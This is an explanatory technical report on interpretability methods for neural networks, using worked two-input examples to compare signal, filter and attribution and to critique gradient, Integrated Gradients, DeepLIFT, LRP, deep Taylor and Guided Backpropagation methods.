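# Signal and attribution methods for interpreting neural network predictions

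## What are signal, filter and attribution?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into one or more numbers, such as a score for "cat". It consists of many small units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and sends the sum to the next layer. Many networks first put the sum through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights, using many examples with known answers, until the outputs are mostly right. In a trained network, the weights are fixed.

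A neural network can be very accurate even though nobody can say why it gave a particular photograph a high score for "cat", because the answer is spread over millions of weights. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for explaining single predictions. Many use the gradient, which lists, for each input value, the rate at which the output would change if that value alone increased slightly. Others pass the output back through the layers using their own rules. For an image, the result is usually another image of the same size, called a heat map when its colours represent a score for each pixel.

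These pictures look alike but have different purposes. Signal methods are meant to show which part of the input carried the information that the network detected. Attribution methods divide the output score among the input features, such as pixels. A model with two inputs and no hidden layers is enough to show how signal and attribution differ from each other and from the gradient.

### A model with two inputs

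Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, generate each data point of their example by the rule

x = a_s y + a_d e

Here y is the number the model has to recover, between −1 and 1, and e is random noise independent of y. The vector a_s = (1, 0) is the direction the input moves when y changes, and a_d = (1, 1) is the direction it moves when e changes. The first coordinate of the input is therefore y + e, and the second is e.

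The term a_s y is the signal, the part of the input that varies with the output. The term a_d e is the distractor, which carries no information about the output. A linear model computes a weighted sum of the two coordinates. To always recover y, it must subtract the second coordinate from the first, so its weights are w = (1, −1). The weight vector is also called a filter because its weights preserve y and cancel the distractor. In a linear model, the gradient equals the filter.

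Suppose that y = 0.5 and e = 0.1.

| Quantity | How to get it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Input | signal plus distractor | (0.6, 0.1) |
| Signal | a_s times 0.5 | (0.5, 0) |
| Distractor | a_d times 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1) |
| Filter | the learned weights | (1, −1) |
| Output | 1 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Ideal attribution | filter times signal, entry by entry | (0.5, 0) |

The last row uses Kindermans and colleagues' definition for a linear model, in which each coordinate's contribution is its weight times its signal: 1 × 0.5 for the first coordinate and −1 × 0 for the second. These contributions add up to the output. The distractor adds nothing because the filter maps it to 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.

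The signal and the attribution are the same pair of numbers here only because the first weight happens to be 1. Measuring both coordinates in millimetres instead of centimetres changes the signal to (5, 0) and the weights to (0.1, −0.1), but the attribution stays at (0.5, 0). The attribution doesn't change because it is in the units of the output, while the signal is in the units of the input.

The filter looks like neither of them. It gives the second coordinate a weight as large as the first, although the second coordinate contains no signal. This matters because it is natural to read importance off the weights. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), who introduced the image-specific saliency map for deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began from a linear model and considered it easy to see that the size of each weight defines the importance of its pixel. By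 that standard the two coordinates here are equally important, and the output is indeed equally sensitive to both. Raising the second by 0.1 while holding the first fixed lowers the output by 0.1. But in this data a change in y never moves the second coordinate, so anyone who uses the weights to see where y shows up in the input will be wrong about that coordinate.

### Why the weights follow the distractor

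Two conditions determine the weights. Their dot product with the signal direction a_s must be 1, so that y keeps its correct scale, and their dot product with the distractor direction a_d must be 0, so that the noise cancels. The second condition makes the weight vector perpendicular to the distractor, whatever the signal is.

Rotating the distractor changes the weights even when the signal direction stays fixed. With a_s = (1, 0), the first weight must always be 1, and the second must take whatever value cancels the distractor. A distractor along (1, 2) gives weights of (1, −0.5). One along (2, 1) gives (1, −2), so the coordinate with no signal in it now has the larger weight in magnitude. One along (1, −1) gives (1, 1), which flips the sign of the second weight. The signal for y = 0.5 is (0.5, 0) in every case. The weights point in the same direction as the signal only when the distractor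 is at right angles to it, along (0, 1).

Rotating the signal has a much smaller effect. With the distractor back at (1, 1), turning a_s to (1, 0.5) changes the weights to (2, −2), which is twice as long but on the same line as before. Turning a_s to (0, 1) gives (−1, 1), also on that line. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) states that the weights change direction with the distractor, while a change in the signal alters only their magnitude.

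The weights alone therefore don't determine the signal. The weights that solve the original example, (1, −1), also solve the problem when a_s = (2, 1), where both coordinates contain information about y, and when a_s = (0, −1), where only the second does. Finding the signal direction also requires looking at the data, for instance at how each input varies together with the output.

A given signal also doesn't determine the weight vector, because infinitely many weight vectors would let it through at the right size, as Kindermans, Müller and colleagues noted in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016). The weights must also cancel the unrelated variation, which narrows the choice.

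The weights point along the signal when every input has its own independent noise of equal strength. A model cannot subtract such noise and can only reduce it by averaging over measurements. The noise also tends to shrink the weights, and the shortest weight vector that still passes the signal at full size points along the signal. So how badly the weights mislead depends on how much structured noise the data contains, meaning noise that affects several inputs together.

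Extending the two-coordinate example to photographs and deep networks requires an argument, part of which is mathematical. For any single input, each ReLU either passes its sum along or outputs zero, so at that input the network equals a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant, and the weights are the gradient. The rest of the argument is closer to intuition. Networks tend to become insensitive to more irrelevant variation with each layer, and Kindermans and colleagues point out that cancelling a distractor is a way of becoming insensitive to it. They also hold that an explanation method should work on a linear model, since that is the simplest neural network. This seems a fair minimum requirement, though meeting it would not show that a method works on a deep network.

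### Suppressor variables

The second coordinate of the example is what statisticians call a suppressor variable, a feature that is statistically independent of the target but improves prediction because it helps cancel noise in other features. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, trace the idea to Horst (1941) and Conger (1974).

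A model that sees both coordinates, y + e and e, can predict y exactly. With only the first it is off by e, and with only the second it can do no better than chance. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) explain this through conditional dependence in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The suppressor, e, gives information about the target, y, only when the other feature is also known. For example, if the first coordinate is 0.6, then y must be 0.5 when the second is 0.1, and 0.2 when the second is 0.4.

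A suppressor differs from both a distractor and a confounder. In the worked example, the distractor is (0.1, 0.1), a part of the input that spreads over both coordinates, whereas the suppressor is the one feature that contains only distractor. A confounder, unlike a suppressor, is associated with the label in the training data. For example, a watermark that appears mostly on photographs of horses is associated with the label "horse", and a model that relies on it may fail on photographs without one.

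The example comes from brain research. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two measurement channels, one of which records a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat while the other records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, with weights of (1, −1). They write that the two non-zero weights show only that the brain signal is present in at least one of the channels. A surgeon who used classifier weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue. But the same weights work well for a brain-computer interface, which only has to decode what a patient intends.

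Haufe and colleagues also constructed a case in which the suppressor gets the larger weight. They drew two classes of data points whose averages differed in the first channel but not in the second, with noise correlated across the two channels. The first channel had a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and the second had a correlation of 0.04. The optimal linear classifier reached a correlation of 0.92 by putting twice as much weight on the second channel as on the first.

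Wilming, Budding and colleagues imagine a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the right baseline and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who then sees that sex influenced the prediction may wrongly conclude that it is a risk factor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes an epilepsy model that detects seizure activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to remove noise. Common explanation methods may then highlight both regions. It is disputed whether highlighting the unaffected region is an error, since the model does use the probe there.

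### Function, signal and attribution

Kindermans and colleagues sort explanation methods into three groups, according to what each kind of picture is a picture of.

| Group | Question | Linear model | Worked example | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | By what operation does the model extract y from the input? | w | (1, −1) | gradients, saliency maps |
| Signal | Which component of the input caused the activation? | a_s y | (0.5, 0) | DeConvNet, Guided Backpropagation, PatternNet |
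| Attribution | How much does each component of the signal contribute to the output? | w times signal, entry by entry | (0.5, 0) | layer-wise relevance propagation, deep Taylor decomposition, PatternAttribution |

DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation work much like the gradient but treat the ReLUs differently in the backward pass. Layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition distribute the output score backward through the network, layer by layer. Kindermans and colleagues propose PatternNet and PatternAttribution. They display functions and signals in the colour channels of the original image, and attributions as heat maps. The methods are grouped by what they are meant to show, whether or not they succeed.

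They describe the groups as complementary, which can be checked for the linear model. The signal (0.5, 0) alone doesn't show that the model needs the second coordinate to remove noise, and the filter (1, −1) alone doesn't show where the information about y is. Their definition of attribution uses both the signal and the filter.

Papers outside this scheme use the words much more loosely. Simonyan and colleagues use "saliency map" specifically for a map of gradient magnitudes. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) treats "saliency" and "feature attribution" as synonyms. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, classify plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation as feature attribution, and also describe attribution to training data and to internal parts of a network. A recent survey,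 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), puts saliency maps under "input attribution" along with SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, three popular methods for scoring input features.

Other papers define attribution more narrowly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the word only for splitting a single prediction into contributions from its features. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) uses "saliency methods" for all three groups and distinguishes attribution by a requirement called completeness, which is that the scores should add up, at least approximately, to the output. The gradient fails this requirement in the worked example, where its scores of 1 and −1 add up to 0 but the output is 0.5.

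In this report, a saliency method is any method that returns a map of importance over the input, including plain gradients. An attribution is a score for each input feature that measures how much it contributed to one output. Some papers call this relevance. The filter is the weight vector that extracts the output. The pattern is the direction in the data along which the input moves when the output changes (a_s in the example).

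Completeness does not determine the scores. Multiplying each weight by the signal gives (0.5, 0), while multiplying each weight by the whole input gives (0.6, −0.1). Both pairs add up to 0.5, but in (0.6, −0.1) the second coordinate gets a negative score for removing the noise.

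## How do attribution methods divide a prediction among its inputs?

Many sets of scores add up to the same output, so an attribution method needs a further rule for choosing one. In their survey of current methods, Sarpong and Commey sort these rules by five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input to compare with, which path to take from the reference to the input, how to perturb the input, and which quantity to conserve while passing a score back through the layers. Most of the methods are designed to produce scores that add up to f(x) − f(x'), the difference between the outputs at the input x and the reference x'.

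These choices have large effects. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey think such disagreement is informative about the model only if the same choices were used for each method.

Two small functions illustrate most of the differences between the methods. One is the linear model with input (0.6, 0.1), weights (1, −1), output 0.5 and ideal attribution (0.5, 0). The other is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1.

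### Gradient times input

The simplest method multiplies each input value by its gradient:

score_i = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

For a linear model, this means multiplying each coefficient by its feature value, which gave (0.6, −0.1) in the previous section.

The attribution (0.6, −0.1) differs from the ideal (0.5, 0) because the distractor contributes 0.1 and −0.1, which cancel in the output but stay visible in a heat map. Kindermans and colleagues say these contributions are why heat maps made this way look noisy.

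The second function shows a different problem, called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) compares x = 2 with a baseline of x = 0. The output differs by 1, and only x could have caused the difference. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input. Smooth functions, without the ReLU's kink, can saturate too. Sarpong and Commey give the example 1 − e^(−5x), which at x = 1 has an output of about 0.993 and a gradient of only 0.034.

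Sundararajan and colleagues define a requirement they call sensitivity. If an input and its baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. Under a companion requirement, a feature the function doesn't depend on must get a score of zero.

### Integrated Gradients

Their own method, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradient along the whole way from the baseline to the input:

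score_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα

The integral is the average gradient on the straight line between the two points. For the saturating function, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. In the linear example, the gradient is the same everywhere, so a baseline of zero again gives (0.6, −0.1).

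The scores add up to f(x) − f(x') because the small changes in output along the line from x' to x sum to the total change. Programs approximate the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to bring the total within 5% of f(x) − f(x').

The attributions depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets 0.5. From (1, 0), only the second feature changes along the line from baseline to input, so it gets the full 1. Both answers are correct because each compares the input with a different baseline. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture as the baseline. They recommend checking that the output at the baseline is near zero, and they also want the baseline to convey "a complete absence of signal". The second requirement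 is needed because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the attributions would partly describe it.

The method has helped find faults in models. In a network that predicts the activity of molecules, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms received identical scores despite having different neighbours. This happened because the architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. In a question classifier, the scores showed that the name "charles" pushed the model towards predicting that the answer would be yes or no.

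### DeepLIFT and Shapley values

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, also uses a reference input but needs only one backward pass. It runs the network on the input and on the reference and records the change in each neuron's value between the two runs. It then computes a multiplier for each step, which is the change in the step's output per unit change in its input. For a weighted connection, the multiplier is the weight. For a ReLU, under DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, it is the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input. DeepLIFT combines multipliers the way gradients are combined, multiplying them along each path through the network and adding the results across paths.

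DeepLIFT handles the flat region of the saturating function by comparing the values at x = 0 and x = 2 in a single step. Between these points, the sum inside the ReLU goes from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is the change in its output divided by the change in its input, which is −1/−2, or 0.5. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so the total multiplier is also 0.5, and the change of 2 in x gets a score of 1.

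Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the joint earnings of a group among its members. The calculation starts with every feature absent and adds the features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in output when it arrives, and its score is the average over all possible orders of arrival:

score_i = average over orders of [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of features added before i, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are present. The simplest way to remove a feature is to set it to its reference value, but other ways of removing it give different scores when features are correlated.

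Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can disagree even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input. Because x₁ is always the smaller number along that line, it gets all the credit, and the attributions are (1, 0). The Shapley calculation changes the features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time. The output stays at 0 until both have changed, so the second feature gets all the credit, and averaging over the two possible orders gives (0.5, 0.5). Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

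A more practical difference is how much computation the methods need. An exact Shapley calculation requires the model's output for every combination of present and absent features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Even a small photograph has thousands of pixels. KernelSHAP, a widely used approximation, samples some of the combinations and estimates the scores with a weighted linear regression.

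### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, presented a way to divide the output without comparing two inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output score and hands it back one layer at a time. Each neuron divides the relevance it receives among the neurons that feed it, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. The z-rule makes each share proportional to what the lower neuron contributed to the sum:

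R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j, with z_ij = x_i w_ij

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 2 and its three inputs contributed 4, 1 and −3 to its sum, which is also 2. The z-rule assigns the inputs relevances of 4, 1 and −3. The shares become very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the rule divides by their sum, which is then close to zero. The epsilon-rule prevents this by adding a small amount to the denominator.

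The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately:

R_i = Σ_j (α z⁺_ij / Σ_k z⁺_kj − β z⁻_ij / Σ_k z⁻_kj) R_j, with α − β = 1

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the positive and negative contributions. With α = 2 and β = 1, the three inputs get 3.2, 0.8 and −2. With α = 1 and β = 0, the negative contributions drop out and the inputs get 1.6, 0.4 and 0. For inputs that are never negative, this version is the same as the z-plus rule. Practitioners often mix rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for example, describes an analysis of tissue images that uses the epsilon-rule in the final classification layer and the alpha-beta rule in the earlier layers.

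The z-rule looks very different from a gradient, but in a ReLU network the two are closely related. Suppose that the relevance of each neuron j in some layer equals its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, R_j = a_j g_j. This is true at the top, where the relevance is the output and its gradient with respect to itself is 1. For an active ReLU, the activation a_j is the sum of the contributions, which is also the denominator in the z-rule. The two cancel:

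R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / a_j) a_j g_j = x_i Σ_j w_ij g_j = x_i g_i

The last step applies the chain rule. An inactive ReLU has zero activation and passes back neither relevance nor gradient, so the relation holds at each layer down to the input, where the z-rule gives exactly gradient times input. The derivation treats a neuron's bias, the constant added to its sum, as one more input with a fixed value.

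Gradient times input is therefore complete for any ReLU network without biases, a wider class than the linear models for which Sarpong and Commey call it complete. For the same reason, the z-rule doesn't avoid saturation, although Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP avoids it by using a baseline. At x = 2, the z-rule assigns the whole output of 1 to the constant in the formula and nothing to x.

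### Which properties do the methods have?

| Method | Linear example | Saturating function at x = 2 | Same scores for equivalent networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (0.6, −0.1) | 0 | yes |
| z-rule, biases counted as inputs | (0.6, −0.1) | 0 | yes, for ReLU networks |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | (0.6, −0.1) | 1 | yes |
| DeepLIFT from zero | (0.6, −0.1) | 1 | no |
| Shapley values from zero | (0.6, −0.1) | 1 | yes |

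The last column is about what Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. Two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same attributions, however differently they compute the output. Otherwise, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains, the scores may carry information about the architecture. Training could also produce either network by chance.

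Their test case is a pair of networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The inner parts differ only when x₁ is below 1, and there both networks output 0. At the input (3, 1), both output 1. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, while DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. In f, the outer ReLU's input starts at −1 for the reference, so half of its change has no effect on the output and the multiplier is 0.5. In g, the inner ReLU already removes this inactive range, so the outer ReLU's multiplier is 1. Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as implementation invariant in one table and as only conditionally invariant in another. This example uses the Rescale rule and supports the conditional listing.

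The z-rule's scores depend on how it treats the biases. If the biases get no share of the relevance, the rule gives the same scores as DeepLIFT, which differ between the two networks. If the biases count as inputs, it gives (3, −1) for both networks and assigns the remaining −1 to the biases. In this case the user has to choose between scores for x₁ and x₂ that add up to the output and scores that are the same for both networks.

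Sundararajan and colleagues used such properties to argue for Integrated Gradients. Citing a theorem from economics about sharing costs, they stated that only methods that integrate gradients along a path satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, linearity and the requirement that irrelevant features score zero. Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' scores. They argued that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike, but acknowledged that Shapley values also qualify if averaging over several paths is allowed. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) later identified flaws in the theoretical case for the method, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* derives the method from other sets of properties.

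Even a correct uniqueness proof would not show that the scores are useful. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that such properties may not be sufficient for a meaningful explanation. In the linear example, Integrated Gradients has all the properties listed here and still gives −0.1 to a coordinate that contains only noise. Any sensitive method must give that coordinate a nonzero score, because changing it alone from 0 to 0.1 lowers the output from 0.6 to 0.5. The ideal attribution of the previous section, filter times signal, always gives it zero and therefore violates sensitivity.

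### The root point as a guess at the distractor

Deep Taylor decomposition offers a derivation for propagation rules like those of LRP. Montavon, Bach and colleagues introduced it in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015). A Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at one point plus its gradient there times the distance moved. If the function is zero at the chosen point, called the root point, the distance term accounts for the whole output and can be split among the inputs. For one active neuron with weights w and root point x₀, this gives

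R_i = w_i (x_i − x₀_i) / (w · x) × R_j, with w · x₀ = 0

Many points satisfy w · x₀ = 0. To pick one, the method starts at the input and moves in one direction until the neuron's sum reaches zero. Each direction yields a different rule. Moving towards the origin yields the z-rule. Moving along the weight vector, which leads to the nearest such point, yields the w²-rule. Moving only in the coordinates with positive weights yields the z-plus rule.

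Kindermans and colleagues recognised that choosing a root point x₀ means guessing which part of the input is signal and which is distractor. By definition, the weights map the root point to zero, as they do the distractor, so x₀ is treated as the distractor and x − x₀ as the signal. In the linear example, the output is zero whenever the two coordinates are equal, so any point (c, c) can be the root point. The scores are then (0.6 − c, c − 0.1), which add up to 0.5 for any c.

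| Rule | Root point, or guessed distractor | Guessed signal | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-rule | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.1) | (0.6, −0.1) |
| w²-rule | (0.35, 0.35) | (0.25, −0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| z-plus rule | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| True values | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

The z-rule treats the entire input as signal. The w²-rule assumes the signal points along the weights, so it divides the credit equally between the informative coordinate and the noise coordinate.

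The z-plus rule gives the correct attribution here, but only because the signal happens to lie in the one coordinate with a positive weight. If the signal direction is (2, 1) instead, the same weights still recover y. With y = 0.5 and e = 0.1, the input is (1.1, 0.6) and the ideal attribution is (1, −0.5), but the z-plus rule still returns (0.5, 0). Its result doesn't change because the two cases differ in how the data vary, not in the weights.

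Montavon and colleagues chose the search direction mainly by the range of values the inputs can take. They recommended the w²-rule for unrestricted inputs, the z-plus rule for inputs that are never negative, and another rule for pixels, which have a minimum and a maximum. Kindermans and colleagues argued in their 2016 paper on noise and distractors that the direction should instead depend on how signal and noise combine to produce the data. The range of a pixel's values doesn't show which part of those values varies with the output. Their later method, PatternAttribution, learns the root point from data.

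The same reasoning applies to baselines. With the distractor (0.1, 0.1) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both return exactly (0.5, 0) on the linear example. This makes precise the requirement that a baseline contain no signal. But the distractor differs from input to input, so no fixed baseline works for all of them. A black image, for example, is right only for an input with no distractor. In *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, Schwarzenberg and Castle found the same problem in a small non-linear network that combined the saturating function with the noise of the linear example. Integrated Gradients handled the flat region but assigned much of the importance to the coordinate that contained only noise.

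### Objections to deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues applied the Taylor expansion layer by layer. They expanded the output in terms of the last hidden layer, then expanded each resulting relevance in terms of the layer below, and so on. They rejected the simpler option of expanding the whole network at once because a suitable root point may be hard to find, tiny and meaningless changes to an input can alter the output greatly, and the gradients of deep networks are noisy. To avoid searching for root points in every layer, they assumed that each neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive constant, so that the rules for a single neuron apply throughout the network.

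Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, object to this derivation. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, each with its own gradient, and the expansion is exact only if the root point lies on the same piece as the input. They prove that applying the expansion layer by layer doesn't enlarge the region of valid root points, and they find nothing in the rules that keeps the root point in that region. Even the origin can be an invalid root point. Montavon and colleagues tried to make it a root by forbidding positive biases. With negative biases, the output at the origin is zero, but so is the gradient, so the origin lies on a different piece from any input with a positive output.

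A test of this point used a network with three layers of ten neurons and random weights, and 1,000 random inputs. With the gamma rule, a variant of LRP that strengthens positive contributions, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, though the theory requires all of them to. In addition, 13.85% of the root points gave the same output as the input and so could not explain it. The network was tiny and untrained, so these percentages can't be applied to image classifiers. But a single counterexample refutes a general guarantee, and deeper networks can have many more pieces.

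Their other main objection is to the freedom in choosing root points. If the root points stay constant on each linear piece, the layer-by-layer procedure reduces to the gradient times the difference between the input and the root point, plus a term for the root point's own relevance. This is close to gradient times input, although the procedure was meant to be more stable than the gradient. If the root points move with the input, the formula also depends on how fast they move, and a suitable choice of that rate can produce any scores. Replacing ReLUs with smooth functions would remove the linear pieces but add higher derivatives with every layer, and nobody knows how these behave.

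Sixt and colleagues showed that z-plus maps can become independent of a network's later layers. Arras and colleagues replied that this might matter only in very deep networks, since the equivalent alpha-beta rule had located the right objects in a benchmark of questions about pictures of simple shapes. Sixt and Landgraf trained a network on the same kind of data, to 93.47% accuracy, and compared 1,000 maps. The maps barely changed when computed for a wrong answer instead of the right one. They did change with the question, because the question enters the network early enough to affect the layers that still shape the map. So a map can mark the correct object without explaining why the network chose one answer over another.

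Defenders of LRP can point out that by 2019 Montavon and colleagues recommended different rules for different layers, and advised asking users what kind of explanation they find most understandable. Sixt and Landgraf see this as confirmation that the theory leaves the choice to the user. Learning the root points from data would at least partly answer the complaint about arbitrary choice, but it would not by itself keep them on the right linear piece. A particular rule may still work well in practice, but its users have to establish this by testing, because the Taylor derivation cannot guarantee it.

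## Do gradients, DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation show the signal?

DeConvNet is a method for looking inside convolutional networks. In these networks, each neuron receives only a small patch of the layer below, and neurons at different positions share the same weights. A feature map contains the activations of one shared set of weights at every position in the image. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used DeConvNet to show "what input pattern originally caused a given activation in the feature maps", an aim close to the definition of the signal.

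The user chooses one activation, sets the others in its layer to zero and reverses the network's operations layer by layer. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window. To reverse it, the backward pass returns each value to its original position, which the forward pass recorded in what Zeiler and Fergus call switches. A ReLU then removes negative values from the reconstruction, and the shared weights spread each remaining value over its patch in the layer below.

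The resulting pictures revealed that one feature map in the fifth layer responded to grass in the background, not to the objects in front of it. Other pictures exposed faults in the first two layers of an existing network, and Zeiler and Fergus improved its accuracy by using smaller patches and spacing them more closely. They also checked the pictures by covering parts of photographs with a grey square. The activity in a feature map dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in the picture. This is good evidence that the method finds the right place, but that place can contain both signal and distractor.

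### Three rules at a ReLU

Simonyan and colleagues showed that DeConvNet is almost the same calculation as the gradient. Both handle convolution and max-pooling the same way on the backward pass, so they differ only at the ReLUs. Let z be a ReLU's input on the forward pass, and let r be the value that arrives from the layer above on the backward pass. The brackets below equal 1 if the condition inside is true and 0 otherwise. The last column applies each rule to four neurons with z = (2, −1, 3, −2) and r = (0.5, 0.8, −0.4, −0.3).

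| Method | Value passed down | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | r × [z > 0] | (0.5, 0, −0.4, 0) |
| DeConvNet | r × [r > 0] | (0.5, 0.8, 0, 0) |
| Guided Backpropagation | r × [z > 0] × [r > 0] | (0.5, 0, 0, 0) |

The gradient blocks neurons that were inactive for this input. DeConvNet ignores whether a neuron was active and blocks negative values from the layer above. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), the lower layers and the image determine what the gradient blocks, while the higher layers determine what DeConvNet blocks.

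Guided Backpropagation applies both masks. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) because DeConvNet produced no recognisable pictures for the higher layers of their network, which had no max-pooling. They masked negative values of r to exclude neurons that lower the activation under study. Their method produced sharp pictures with or without switches. They pointed out that neither Guided Backpropagation nor DeConvNet computes a true gradient.

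The three rules treat ReLUs differently, but a linear model has none, so they all give the same direction. In the two-input example, that is the direction of the filter, (1, −1), although the signal lies along (1, 0). DeConvNet returns (0.5, −0.5) because it starts from the activation instead of from 1. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that neither DeConvNet nor Guided Backpropagation is guaranteed to show the signal. In a deep network, both methods add up the weight vectors of many neurons, which amounts to assuming that each neuron's signal lies along its weights. Measurements by Kindermans and colleagues in a trained image classifier suggest that this assumption is poor beyond the first layer.

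Adding ReLUs can make the result worse even when the function stays linear. The network

f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

equals x₁ − x₂ for every input. At (0.6, 0.1), all three methods again return (1, −1). At (−0.4, 0.1), the output is −0.5. The gradient and DeConvNet still return (1, −1), but Guided Backpropagation returns (0, 0), because the first neuron is inactive and the second has a negative r. The blank map is a product of how the network computes its output, since the linear model with the same outputs gets (1, −1).

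### Why the pictures look like the input

If gradients, DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation agree on linear models, a linear model cannot explain why their pictures of deep networks look so different. Gradient maps are noisy but change with the class being explained, while DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation give clean pictures that barely change. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, looked for the cause in an untrained network.

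Their starting case has three layers: the image, one convolutional layer with a ReLU, and an output layer with one score per class. They draw all the weights at random from a bell curve centred on zero. For each image patch p, the methods return a weighted sum of the filters w_i, where v_i is the weight from filter i's neuron at that position to the chosen class:

- Gradient: Σ_i v_i [w_i · p > 0] w_i
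- DeConvNet: Σ_i ReLU(v_i) w_i
- Guided Backpropagation: Σ_i ReLU(v_i) [w_i · p > 0] w_i

Suppose a patch has two pixels, p = (1, 0), and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter appears twice, once with an output weight of 1 and once with −1. Only the first two filters have a positive dot product with p. Guided Backpropagation keeps their copies with positive output weights and returns (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which points along the patch. The gradient also includes their copies with negative output weights, so it returns (2, 0) − (2, 0) = (0, 0). DeConvNet keeps the positive-weight copies of all four filters, which also sum to (0, 0).

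With random weights, the cancellation is imperfect and leaves noise, but the principle is the same. Filters with a positive sum on a patch lean towards it, while their components in other directions average out. If c is the standard deviation of the weights, the average of w_i [w_i · p > 0] is

c / √(2π) × p / ‖p‖

where ‖p‖ is the length of p. The backward ReLU ensures that these contributions add up instead of cancelling. Once Guided Backpropagation has put every patch back in its place, the result resembles the original image, whichever class the user chose.

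For a layer of many random filters applied to the input (0.6, 0.1), Guided Backpropagation would return a multiple of (0.6, 0.1), which includes the distractor. Its estimate of the signal is the filter for a single linear neuron and the whole input for a large random layer, and both estimates are wrong in the two-input example.

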